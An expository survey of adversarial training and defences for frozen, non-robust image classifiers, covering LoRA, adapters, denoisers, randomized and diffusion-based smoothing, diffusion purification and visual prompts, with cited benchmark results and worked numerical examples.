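# Adversarial training with adapters, LoRA and visual prompts on frozen non-robust models

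## Adversarial training, frozen models and small updates

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model more resistant to small, malicious changes to its input. During training, an attack algorithm alters each example to make the model err, and the model learns from the altered version. The usual method updates every weight of the network. To save resources, researchers have also tried taking a pretrained network (the backbone) and training only a small set of parameters that they add to it or select from it, while keeping the rest frozen. Most such backbones are non-robust, meaning that their pretraining included no maliciously altered inputs. It is not obvious that a small update can protect a non-robust backbone as well as retraining the whole network would.

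### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, each between 0 and 255, or between 0 and 1 after division by 255. An adversarial example is a copy of a correctly classified image in which an attacker has shifted these numbers slightly, within a set limit, so that the classifier picks a wrong class. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the formal version. Let $g_k(z)$ be the classifier's score for class $k$ on image $z$, and let $x$ be the original image, of true class $c$. Then $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if it is a valid image and

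$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad\text{and}\quad d(x,z) \le \epsilon .$$

The distance $d$ is usually the largest change to any single value in the image (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) gives 4/255 and 8/255 as common budgets. At 8/255, the attacker may change every value by up to 8 units on the 0–255 scale, which people rarely notice.

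An undefended classifier has practically no resistance to attacks at this budget. In *FullLoRA*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a ViT-B, the base-sized vision transformer, in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence of vectors. The trained model classified 98.65% of the unaltered test images correctly and 0% of the attacked ones.

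### Training as a min-max problem

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote adversarial training as two nested optimisation problems:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, $x$ an image, $y$ its label and $\mathcal S$ the set of changes that the budget allows. The loss $L$ is large when the network gives the right label a low probability. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the allowed change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. In the outer minimisation, the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that change. If the worst-case loss on an image is small enough, no allowed change can make the network misclassify it. But nobody can solve the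 inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice an attack is used to approximate the maximum, and the guarantee depends on how close the attack gets.

Freezing most of the network alters only the outer problem. *Adapters* (2023), a paper on a software library for small updates, has a convenient notation: $\Theta$ for the pretrained parameters and $\Phi$ for the ones that training may change, where $\Phi$ can be newly added or a subset of $\Theta$. With that split the objective becomes

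$$\min_{\Phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L\big(f_{\Theta,\Phi}(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Adversarial training still computes the attack through the complete network $f_{\Theta,\Phi}$, but updates only the tunable parameters $\Phi$. The attack includes the frozen parameters $\Theta$ because an attacker has no reason to treat them differently.

The usual stand-in for the inner maximum is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives for each pixel value the direction in which the loss rises, and moves every value a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction. It then pulls back any value that has left the budget (the projection, written $\Pi$) and repeats:

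$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big).$$

PGD-20 takes 20 such steps. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step as large as the whole budget.

### One training step with numbers

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale. For example, one of the 3,072 values in a photograph of a cat might start at 120, so it could range from 112 to 128. (The pixel values, probabilities and gradients here are invented for illustration.) The attack begins at a random point in that range, say 123. If the gradient is positive, the first two steps raise the value to 125 and then 127. The third would raise it to 129, but the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient's sign flips at the fourth step, the value drops to 126. If the sign then flips back, the fifth step raises the value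 to 128, and the projection keeps it there for the last two. All the other values change at the same time, each according to the sign of its own gradient. By the end, the network's probability for "cat" has dropped from 0.90 to 0.05, and the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln p$ for the right class, has risen from 0.11 to 3.00.

The trainer then holds the attacked image fixed and computes the gradient of the loss again, this time with respect to $\Phi$. With a learning rate of 0.01, a tunable parameter with value 0.020 and gradient 0.4 moves to 0.016. The frozen weights don't change. In real training, the gradient is averaged over a batch of images, and each time the same cat image is used again, the attack is recomputed from scratch against the updated network.

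Adversarial training treats the attacked image as a constant when computing the weight gradient, even though the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which for smooth functions makes the gradient at the inner maximum a valid descent direction for the min-max problem. The theorem's conditions don't hold in practice, because real networks contain kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues defend the method empirically, reporting that the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their training runs.

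Most of the computation in this example comes from the attack steps. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, so seven steps and one update need eight pairs of passes, where ordinary training needs one. Freezing the backbone does not reduce this number. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models*, point out that even in ordinary training, the gradient for a small trainable part near the input has to pass back through the entire frozen backbone. The intermediate results needed for this usually take up most of the GPU memory, so the actual savings are smaller than the parameter counts suggest.

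### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of images it still classifies correctly under attack, and the figure is hard to interpret without knowing the attack and the budget. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At a budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under PGD-20.

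Making a model more robust usually lowers its clean accuracy, so a small update has to be judged on both robust and clean accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues applied full adversarial fine-tuning (adversarial training that updates all weights of a pretrained model) to ViT-B, robust accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 0% to 52.85%, but clean accuracy fell by almost 16 points, to 82.83%.

PGD can also overstate a defence's robustness. Croce and Hein traced this partly to its fixed step size and partly to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks to zero when the network's confidence in its answer is close to 100%. They proposed AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that does not depend on the network's confidence. A third, FAB, searches for the smallest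 change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 79.67% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of PGD but only 40.22% under the full ensemble.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 published models without random components, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. For a model from Mądry and colleagues, the figure fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, though some later users have made stronger claims for it.

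Gradient masking causes many of the larger drops. The defence leaves the attacker with useless or misleading gradients, so PGD fails even though adversarial examples exist within the budget. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, found that seven relied on this effect, and broke six of those completely and one partially.

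The simplest sign that a many-step attack has got stuck is that a one-step attack beats it, since a longer search should never do worse. Against the defence in *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024), the longer attack was stronger, as expected, with accuracy at 76.31% against one PGD step and 43.65% against twenty. Accuracy also fell as the perturbation budget grew, to 10.70% at 16/255 and to zero at 64/255. If it had levelled off above zero, that would have been another warning, because an attacker with an unlimited budget can always succeed.

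Passing these checks does not prove that a defence is robust. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes four defences that showed no clear sign of gradient masking but whose robustness was still overestimated, because one term of the attacker's loss dominated the others and pushed the attack in a poor direction. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, is a more demanding test.

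Most of these measurements are old, and the networks tested are small by present standards. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still uses the same benchmarks, including CIFAR-10, PGD-20 and AutoAttack.

### Where the trainable part sits

The part furthest from the backbone's weights is a denoiser, a separate network $g$ placed before the frozen classifier $f$, so the prediction is $f(g(x))$. It is meant to remove the attacker's perturbation and leave the image otherwise almost unchanged. Athalye and colleagues note that if $g$ is smooth, an attacker can often defeat it by computing gradients through both networks together, so a denoiser trained without such attacks offers little protection.

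A pixel prompt is a trained pattern that the defender adds to the image, either the same for every image or one per class. *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models* (2022) applied the idea to ordinary tasks, using one learned pattern to make a frozen model perform a new classification task. Pixel prompts are awkward for defence because the pattern is fixed in advance, and the attacker then chooses how to change the same pixels.

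A vision transformer turns image patches into a sequence of vectors. A prompt token is an extra trained vector added to that sequence, where the attention layers can mix it with the patch vectors. *Visual Prompt Tuning* (2022) adds these tokens either at the first layer only or at every layer.

An adapter is a small trainable module between the layers of the frozen network. The original design, from *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019), passes the signal through a narrow bottleneck and starts close to the identity function, so at first it barely changes the network's behavior.

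Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a trainable low-rank correction to existing weight matrices instead of inserting modules between layers. Finally, the trainer can update selected weights of the backbone without adding any parameters. The sparse method of 2026 trains 3.6% of ViT-B's parameters in this way.

### The arithmetic of LoRA

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, replace a frozen weight matrix $W$ of size $d \times k$ by

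$$W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times k},$$

where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ and $k$. Only $A$ and $B$ are trainable. $B$ starts at zero, so the product is zero too, and adversarial training begins from exactly the non-robust backbone. After training, the product can be added into $W$ once and for all, and the finished network runs as fast as the original.

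The attention matrices in ViT-B are 768 by 768, so each has 589,824 entries. At rank 32, $B$ and $A$ have 768 × 32 = 24,576 entries each, or 49,152 together, which is one twelfth of the full matrix. Yuan and colleagues apply LoRA to five matrices in each of the network's 12 layers: three of this size and two of 768 by 3,072, which need 122,880 parameters each. This gives 4.72 million trainable parameters, about 5.5% of the 85.15 million trained in full fine-tuning.

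The saving is worthwhile only if the change a task requires is close to low-rank. Hu and colleagues proposed this hypothesis and supported it with ordinary language tasks, where LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning. Robustness may require more than a low-rank change. Mądry and colleagues found that resisting strong attacks takes a much larger network than classifying clean images does, and that small networks trained with PGD sometimes learned only to predict a single class. Their finding applies only loosely to small updates, because a frozen ViT-B keeps its full capacity and only the update is small, although that capacity was not trained for robustness.

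### Why train so little

The first reason is availability. Ngnawé and colleagues observe that nearly all widely used pretrained models in public repositories are non-robust. A robust backbone makes the later steps considerably easier, but robust pretraining takes a lot of compute and is uncommon. Anyone who wants a robust classifier for a particular task will therefore usually have to start from a non-robust model.

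Small updates also save storage, because full fine-tuning produces a complete new set of weights for every task. Hu and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, a language model from 2020 whose weights occupy 350 gigabytes. A hundred fully fine-tuned versions would take about 35 terabytes, while one shared copy with a hundred LoRA updates takes about 354 gigabytes. This argument is weak for a single ViT-B, whose weights take up roughly 340 megabytes at four bytes each, but it gets stronger with larger models and more tasks.

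Full adversarial fine-tuning is the natural standard for judging small updates, but its results vary so much between datasets that a small update can match it and still perform badly. Ngnawé and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned all the weights of a non-robust vision transformer at a constant perturbation budget of 4/255. This gave 68.14% clean and 41.64% robust accuracy on Caltech, a collection of varied everyday objects, but only 6.40% and 2.80% on Aircraft, where the classes are similar-looking aeroplanes.

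## Denoisers placed in front of a frozen classifier

A denoiser cleans each image before it reaches a frozen, off-the-shelf classifier. Unlike a pixel prompt, it computes a separate correction for every image. Some of the denoisers below have more parameters than the classifier they protect, but one denoiser can serve several classifiers, including ones whose weights the defender cannot see.

### Training on the classifier's own features

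Training a denoiser to restore the original pixel values barely helped in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017), which tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At a budget of 4/255, the denoiser reduced the average pixel error of attacked images from 0.0177 to 0.0140, but the classifier's accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 20.0%. The small perturbation that remained grew from layer to layer in the classifier, until the top layers were almost as distorted as without a denoiser.

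They therefore measured the error inside the classifier:

$$L = \lVert f_l(\hat x) - f_l(x) \rVert_1 .$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $\hat x$ is the denoised version of the attacked image, and $f_l$ is the output of the frozen classifier at a layer near the top. Training changed only the denoiser's weights and used 30,000 clean images, 210,000 attacked versions of them and no labels. The variant that compared the final class scores reached 75.2% accuracy on attacked images at 4/255 and 69.2% at 16/255, while clean accuracy fell by half a point, to 76.2%. Its output contained more pixel noise than the attacked images did, because the denoiser was adding perturbations of its own that helped the classifier.

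These attacks targeted the classifier and ignored the denoiser. Liao and colleagues concede in a footnote that their "white-box" attacks were oblivious in this sense. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. At 4/255, accuracy fell to 0%, and the attacker could always choose which wrong class the model predicted. The defence failed largely because Liao and colleagues generated the attacked training images in advance and never recomputed them against the denoiser, which left out the inner maximisation of adversarial training.

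### Denoised smoothing

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, gave the denoiser a different job. It removes random noise that the defender adds on purpose, and makes no attempt to remove the attacker's perturbation. The method builds on randomized smoothing, which turns any classifier into a vote over noisy copies of the image:

1. Make $N$ copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value.
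2. Run each copy through the denoiser.
3. Classify each result with the frozen classifier.
4. Return the class with the most votes, or abstain if its lead could be due to chance.
5. From the vote counts, estimate a lower bound $p_A$ on the winning class's probability and an upper bound $p_B$ on the runner-up's, and compute a certified radius.

The radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

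where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. No change to the image with a Euclidean length below $R$ can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. This length (the $\ell_2$ norm) is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The guarantee holds because changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and no classifier can produce very different vote shares on them.

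In a hypothetical example with $\sigma = 0.25$, the classifier labels 9,600 of 10,000 noisy copies "cat". With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of "cat" is at least 0.953, so the runner-up's is at most 0.047. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to these bounds gives 1.675 and −1.675, so the radius is 0.125 × 3.35 = 0.42. If the classifier labeled only 6,000 copies "cat", the radius would be about 0.05. Even if it labeled all 10,000 "cat", the radius would be at most 0.80 at this noise level. A larger radius requires more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

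Ordinary classifiers are inaccurate on images with Gaussian noise, so without a denoiser their votes are split among different classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. For an ImageNet ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, Salman and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 4% at radius 0.5 without a denoiser and 33% with one. A ResNet-50 whose weights were all trained on noisy images reached 52%. At radius 1.0, the frozen classifier with a denoiser reached 14% and the network trained on noisy images reached 39%.

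The best ImageNet denoiser was trained first to restore pixels and then to make the classifier give the denoised image the same label as the clean one. As in the earlier work, training with the classifier's output gave better results, although the images looked worse.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers every attack within its radius, including attacks not yet invented. A poor denoiser makes the radii smaller but cannot make them wrong. A certificate can still be wrong because of sampling error, but the defender can set the probability of this in advance, for instance at one in a thousand. The guarantee applies only to the vote over many denoised copies, so classifying a single copy gives no certificate.

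An attack test gives weaker evidence than certification, because a better attack may succeed where the tested one failed. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower bound, apart from sampling error.

Certified radii are also small next to the budgets used in most attack tests. An ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A change of Euclidean length 0.5, spread evenly, moves each value by only a third of a unit on the 0–255 scale. An attack that moves every value by 4 units has a length of about 6.1, more than twelve times the certified radius. A certified accuracy of 33% at radius 0.5 is therefore not comparable to a robust accuracy of 33% at 4/255.

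### Classifiers reachable only by queries

Training a denoiser on the classifier's output normally requires gradients through the classifier, which customers of commercial image-recognition services do not have. Salman and colleagues instead trained the denoiser on public substitute classifiers. On ImageNet, this lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by only two points, from 33% to 31%. They also put such denoisers in front of commercial services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. This improved certified accuracy on all four, though they used only 100 test images.

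Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, did without substitutes by using zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates a gradient from function values alone. The defender changes one input value $z_i$ by a small amount $\mu$, queries the classifier again and records how much the loss $\ell$ changes:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{\ell(z + \mu e_i) - \ell(z)}{\mu}.$$

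Estimating the full gradient for a CIFAR-10 image takes over 3,000 queries, one per value. Zhang and colleagues first tried 192 random directions instead, but the estimates were too noisy. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 5.06%, compared with 30.22% with true gradients. They then placed an autoencoder between the denoiser and the classifier. Its encoder compresses the image to 192 numbers, and its decoder expands them back into an image. They treated the decoder as part of the unknown classifier, so 192 queries were enough to test every coordinate, and certified accuracy rose to 35.50%. This is higher than the result with true gradients and no autoencoder, probably because the autoencoder itself smooths the image. Using both the autoencoder and true gradients gave 38.50%.

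Training without true gradients is slow. An epoch (one pass over the training set) took about 29 minutes on one GPU, compared with one minute with true gradients, so the full schedule of 600 epochs would take about twelve days. It also requires 192 queries per image, or 9.6 million queries per epoch for 50,000 training images. If a service charges by the query, a substitute classifier looks more practical.

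### A diffusion model as the denoiser

Diffusion models are image generators that learn to remove Gaussian noise of many different strengths, so denoised smoothing can use them as they are. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, did this without training anything. A diffusion model expects its input at step $t$ in the form $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\alpha_t$ falls as $t$ rises. The defender looks up the step at which

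$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t},$$

multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, and calls the model once.

On ImageNet, with a diffusion model of 552 million parameters as the denoiser, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose to 71.1%, from 57% for the best earlier method of any kind. Accuracy on unaltered images was 82.8%. However, the classifier had also changed, from a ResNet-50 to a much stronger transformer with 305 million parameters, so the denoiser accounts for only part of the gain. The CIFAR-10 experiments separate the two effects better. With a convolutional classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 55.7%, against 41% for the older denoiser. A vision transformer pretrained on more data raised it to 63.0%. Fine-tuning the convolutional classifier on denoised images gave 63.8%, which suggests that a frozen classifier loses several points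 because denoised images differ from the ones it was trained on.

The advantage disappears at large radii. At radius 3.0 on ImageNet, the method certified 13.1% of images, while several networks trained specifically for smoothing exceeded 20%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under heavy noise the diffusion model generates details that belong to another class. The usual step-by-step denoising, which adds fresh noise at every step, gave worse results than a single call to the model. A deterministic multi-step sampler did better than both but took 35 calls per image. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the convolutional classifier recognised 73.0% of the images denoised this way, compared with 64.0% after a single call.

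This remained the basic construction in 2025. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) builds its base classifiers from a diffusion denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the mismatch between denoised and clean images, and notes that iterative denoising is slow and lets errors accumulate. According to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), smoothing could still certify robustness only against small attacks and lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

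### Diffusion purification and its re-evaluation

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model without the vote. It adds a moderate amount of noise to the image once, removes it in many small denoising steps, and classifies the result once. The noise is meant to mask the attacker's perturbation. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as noise increases. However, too much noise also erases the object in the picture. The proof gives no certified radius for an individual image, so the evidence for DiffPure's robustness depends on testing it against attacks.

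In its first tests, DiffPure appeared much more robust than adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it had 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 89.02% clean accuracy, compared with 65.24% and 87.50% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture without extra data. DiffPure also did better against other kinds of attack, since it had not been trained on any particular one. Against small spatial distortions, its accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 4.8% for a network adversarially trained at 8/255.

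But these figures relied on approximate gradients. Computing an exact gradient requires backpropagating through every denoising step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) gives the example of a 2-gigabyte diffusion model that needs up to 25 gigabytes after five steps. Nie and colleagues avoided this problem with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

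Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead attacked through a shortened version of the purifier, with fewer and longer steps, and computed its gradient directly. Because the purifier is random, they averaged each gradient over 20 runs, a technique called expectation over transformation. For comparison they also tried BPDA, an older technique that replaces a difficult gradient with a simple approximation. The results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 differ widely:

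| Attack | Gradient through the purifier | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Simple approximation | 81.45% |
| PGD, averaged | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack | Direct, shortened purifier | 63.60% |
| PGD, averaged | Direct, shortened purifier | 46.84% |

The accuracy of another diffusion purifier, GDMP, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. AutoAttack is usually the stricter test, but it was weaker than PGD here. It also overestimated the robustness of a front end with a skip connection (see the section on adaptive attacks). *ADBM* (2024) later computed the full gradient by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, and measured DiffPure's accuracy at 45.83% with 100 denoising steps, or 41.21% with a different sampler. *DiffAttack* (2023) also reports successful attacks on diffusion purifiers. DiffPure's true accuracy under attack is therefore probably in the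 mid-forties or lower, about 20 points below that of the adversarially trained network it had seemed to beat.

More recent work supports the lower figures. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) accepts that the early results were overestimates, and *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes purifiers as particularly susceptible once the attacker's gradients are accurate. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that BPDA does poorly because its usual approximation treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. This is nearly true of blurring or JPEG compression, but a diffusion purifier makes large changes even to clean images.

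Tests of new purifiers vary in strictness. *NADD* (2026) favours the shortened process and averages over 20 runs. *PurSAMERE* (2026) removes the randomness and gives the attacker the random seed, but its attack still uses BPDA with up to 200 steps, and extra steps help little if the gradient points the wrong way.

An attack with exact gradients can still overestimate robustness if it stops too early. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers on web pages shown to AI agents, with gradients through every denoising step. When the attack ran longer on 20 pages, one purifier's accuracy fell another 15 points, though with so few pages the plausible range is 2.5 to 30. At a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn any page uniformly grey, yet two purifiers still had accuracies of 30% and 35% on ten pages. Unless guessing gives similar accuracies, the attack was still missing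 adversarial examples.

Thorough tests also take a lot of compute. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports about 2,000 GPU hours for one limited attack on a diffusion purifier. A second attack, on a weaker defence with nine denoising steps, succeeded after two days on two A100 data-centre GPUs.

### Inference cost

An adversarially fine-tuned classifier needs one forward pass, and a feature-guided denoiser adds a pass through a second network. DiffPure runs dozens of denoising steps before the classifier's single pass, and Nie and colleagues themselves considered it too slow for real-time use.

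Smoothing runs the denoiser and classifier on every noisy copy of an image. Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image to certify CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 pipeline processed 825 copies per second on an A100, so one certificate took about two minutes. For ImageNet they report 1.5 seconds per copy, or just over four hours per certificate. Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes far fewer copies, perhaps ten.

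Certifying with fewer noisy copies of each image saves time but shrinks the certified radius. Salman and colleagues could afford only 100 queries per image for the commercial services. At their noise level of 0.25 and 99.9% confidence, even 100 unanimous votes give a radius of at most about 0.38, so they could not certify any image at a radius of 0.5.

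## Prompts and reprogramming patterns added to the pixels

Unlike a denoiser, a fixed pixel prompt adds almost no computation at inference, because the defender only adds a precomputed pattern to each image.

### From reprogramming to visual prompting

The technique began in 2018 with adversarial reprogramming, which Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein introduced as a way to misuse other people's models. One fixed pattern added to every input makes a frozen network perform a task it wasn't trained for. In *Unadversarial Examples* (2021), Salman, Ilyas and colleagues used such patterns to help a network recognise images unlike its training data. Bahng and colleagues called the idea visual prompting in 2022. Xiao and colleagues complain that researchers often use this name interchangeably with visual prompt tuning, which uses prompt tokens instead (see the next section).

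A reprogrammed classifier also needs a rule for converting its outputs into the new task's classes. An ImageNet network returns 1,000 scores, while the new task may have ten classes. Random label mapping assigns one ImageNet class to each new class before training, so the prompt may have to make the network classify every satellite photograph of a forest as "teapot". Iterative label mapping updates the assignments after each training iteration, based on what the network most often predicts for each new class. With an ordinary ResNet-50 and a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Visual Prompting*, measured 9.83% accuracy with random mapping and 26.23% with iterative mapping. CLIP, a model that compares images with text, needs no mapping because it scores an image against the names of the new classes. Mapping is also unnecessary when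 a prompt defends a classifier on its original task.

### One pattern for every image

Chen, Lorenz and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness*, were the first to train a pixel prompt adversarially. Their universal prompt $p$ solves

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal C}\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x+p,\,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(x'+p,\,y)\Big].$$

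The first term is the loss on clean images, the second is the loss on attacked ones, and $\lambda$ (here 1) sets the balance between them. The set $\mathcal C$ confines the pattern to the image border and keeps the pixel values valid.

The experiment used CIFAR-10 and an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The prompt was 8 pixels wide. If that means 8 pixels on each side, it covers three-quarters of a 32 by 32 image. Without a prompt, the network had 94.92% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD. The universal prompt raised robust accuracy to 16.9%, but clean accuracy fell to 27.75%, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten classes.

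Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the limited capacity of a single pattern. A geometric argument is more specific, though it is reasoning and not an experimental result. Without a prompt, the attacker can reach every point within $\epsilon$ of $x$. With the prompt, the attacker can reach every point within $\epsilon$ of $x+p$. The region has moved, but its size and shape are the same, and the frozen network is exactly as steep at each point as it was before. To a first approximation, the attacker can raise the loss by

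$$\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x \ell(x+p,\,y)\rVert_1 ,$$

the budget times the sum of the absolute gradients. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image had a gradient of 0.05 (an invented figure), the loss could rise by about 4.8, enough to ruin almost any prediction.

A fixed prompt can therefore help only by moving images to regions where the network happens to be flatter. It must add the same displacement to every image while keeping the classes distinguishable. Nothing in ordinary training favors such regions. The few points of robustness that Chen and colleagues obtained may come from regions where the network predicts one of a few classes almost regardless of the input, which would fit the low clean accuracy.

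Clipping complicates the argument because it can cancel the attacker's changes. If the prompt raises a pixel value from 200 to 300, clipping returns it to 255. The attacker's 8 units then have no effect, since any value from 292 to 308 also becomes 255. A pattern that saturated the whole border would leave only the central 16 by 16 pixels open to attack. With the same gradients as before, the possible rise in loss would shrink from 4.8 to 1.2, but the pattern would also erase the part of the picture in the border. Clipping can also mask gradients. If the prompt raises a pixel to 258, the attacker could still bring it down to 250, but the gradient there is zero, so PGD may miss this change.

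Some reprogramming methods shrink the task image and place it inside a learned frame, so the pattern surrounds the image instead of overlapping it. Shrinking the image lowers its resolution, but if the attacker can alter only the small image, they can't change most of the network's inputs.

### One pattern per class

Chen and colleagues next trained ten prompts, one for each CIFAR-10 class. At test time nobody knows the class, so the defender adds each prompt in turn and asks how confident the network is in that prompt's own class. With $f_i$ for the confidence in class $i$ and $p_i$ for its prompt, the prediction is

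$$i^* = \arg\max_i f_i(x+p_i).$$

Chen and colleagues first trained each class's prompt separately, which did worse than the universal prompt, with 19.69% clean accuracy and 13.91% under ten-step PGD. The "cat" prompt was trained only on cat images, so it could minimise its loss by making the network output "cat" for every image. In their tests, the network gave nearly all images the class of whichever prompt they were combined with, as if the prompt were a backdoor trigger (a hidden pattern that forces a chosen output). The highest confidence across the ten prompts therefore carries little information about the image.

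The full method, class-wise adversarial visual prompting (C-AVP), trains the prompts jointly and adds three penalties. The table applies these penalties to an invented example, a photograph of a cat. With the "cat" prompt, the model's confidence in "cat" is 0.60. With the "dog" prompt, its confidence is 0.90 in "dog" and 0.05 in "cat".

| Aim of the penalty | Quantity that training reduces | Value for the cat |
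|---|---|---|
| The correct prompt wins the selection | $\max_{k\ne y} f_k(x+p_k) - f_y(x+p_y)$ | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
| A wrong prompt does not force its own class | $f_i(x+p_i) - f_y(x+p_i)$, for $i\ne y$ | 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 |
| The true class scores highest under its own prompt | $\max_{k\ne y} f_y(x+p_k) - f_y(x+p_y)$ | 0.05 − 0.60 = −0.55 |

Each penalty stops having an effect once its quantity falls below −0.1, so in the example, training would push down the 0.30 and the 0.85 but not the −0.55.

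C-AVP improved considerably on the simpler versions, as the results at 8/255 show:

| Prompt | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.92% | 0% | 0% |
| Universal, trained on clean images | 94.48% | 0% | 0% |
| Universal, adversarially trained | 27.75% | 16.9% | 16.7% |
| Per class, trained separately | 19.69% | 13.91% | 13.58% |
| Per class, C-AVP | 57.57% | 34.75% | 33.63% |

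Even so, the defended network misclassifies more than two in five unaltered images. Its clean accuracy is about 30 points lower than that of Mądry and colleagues' fully trained CIFAR-10 network, and its accuracy under PGD-20, 34.62%, is about 11 points lower. The two networks have different architectures. Chen and colleagues put more weight on speed, and report inference 42 times faster than with earlier test-time defences. But the selection rule needs one forward pass per class, so it runs ten passes on CIFAR-10 and would need a thousand on ImageNet.

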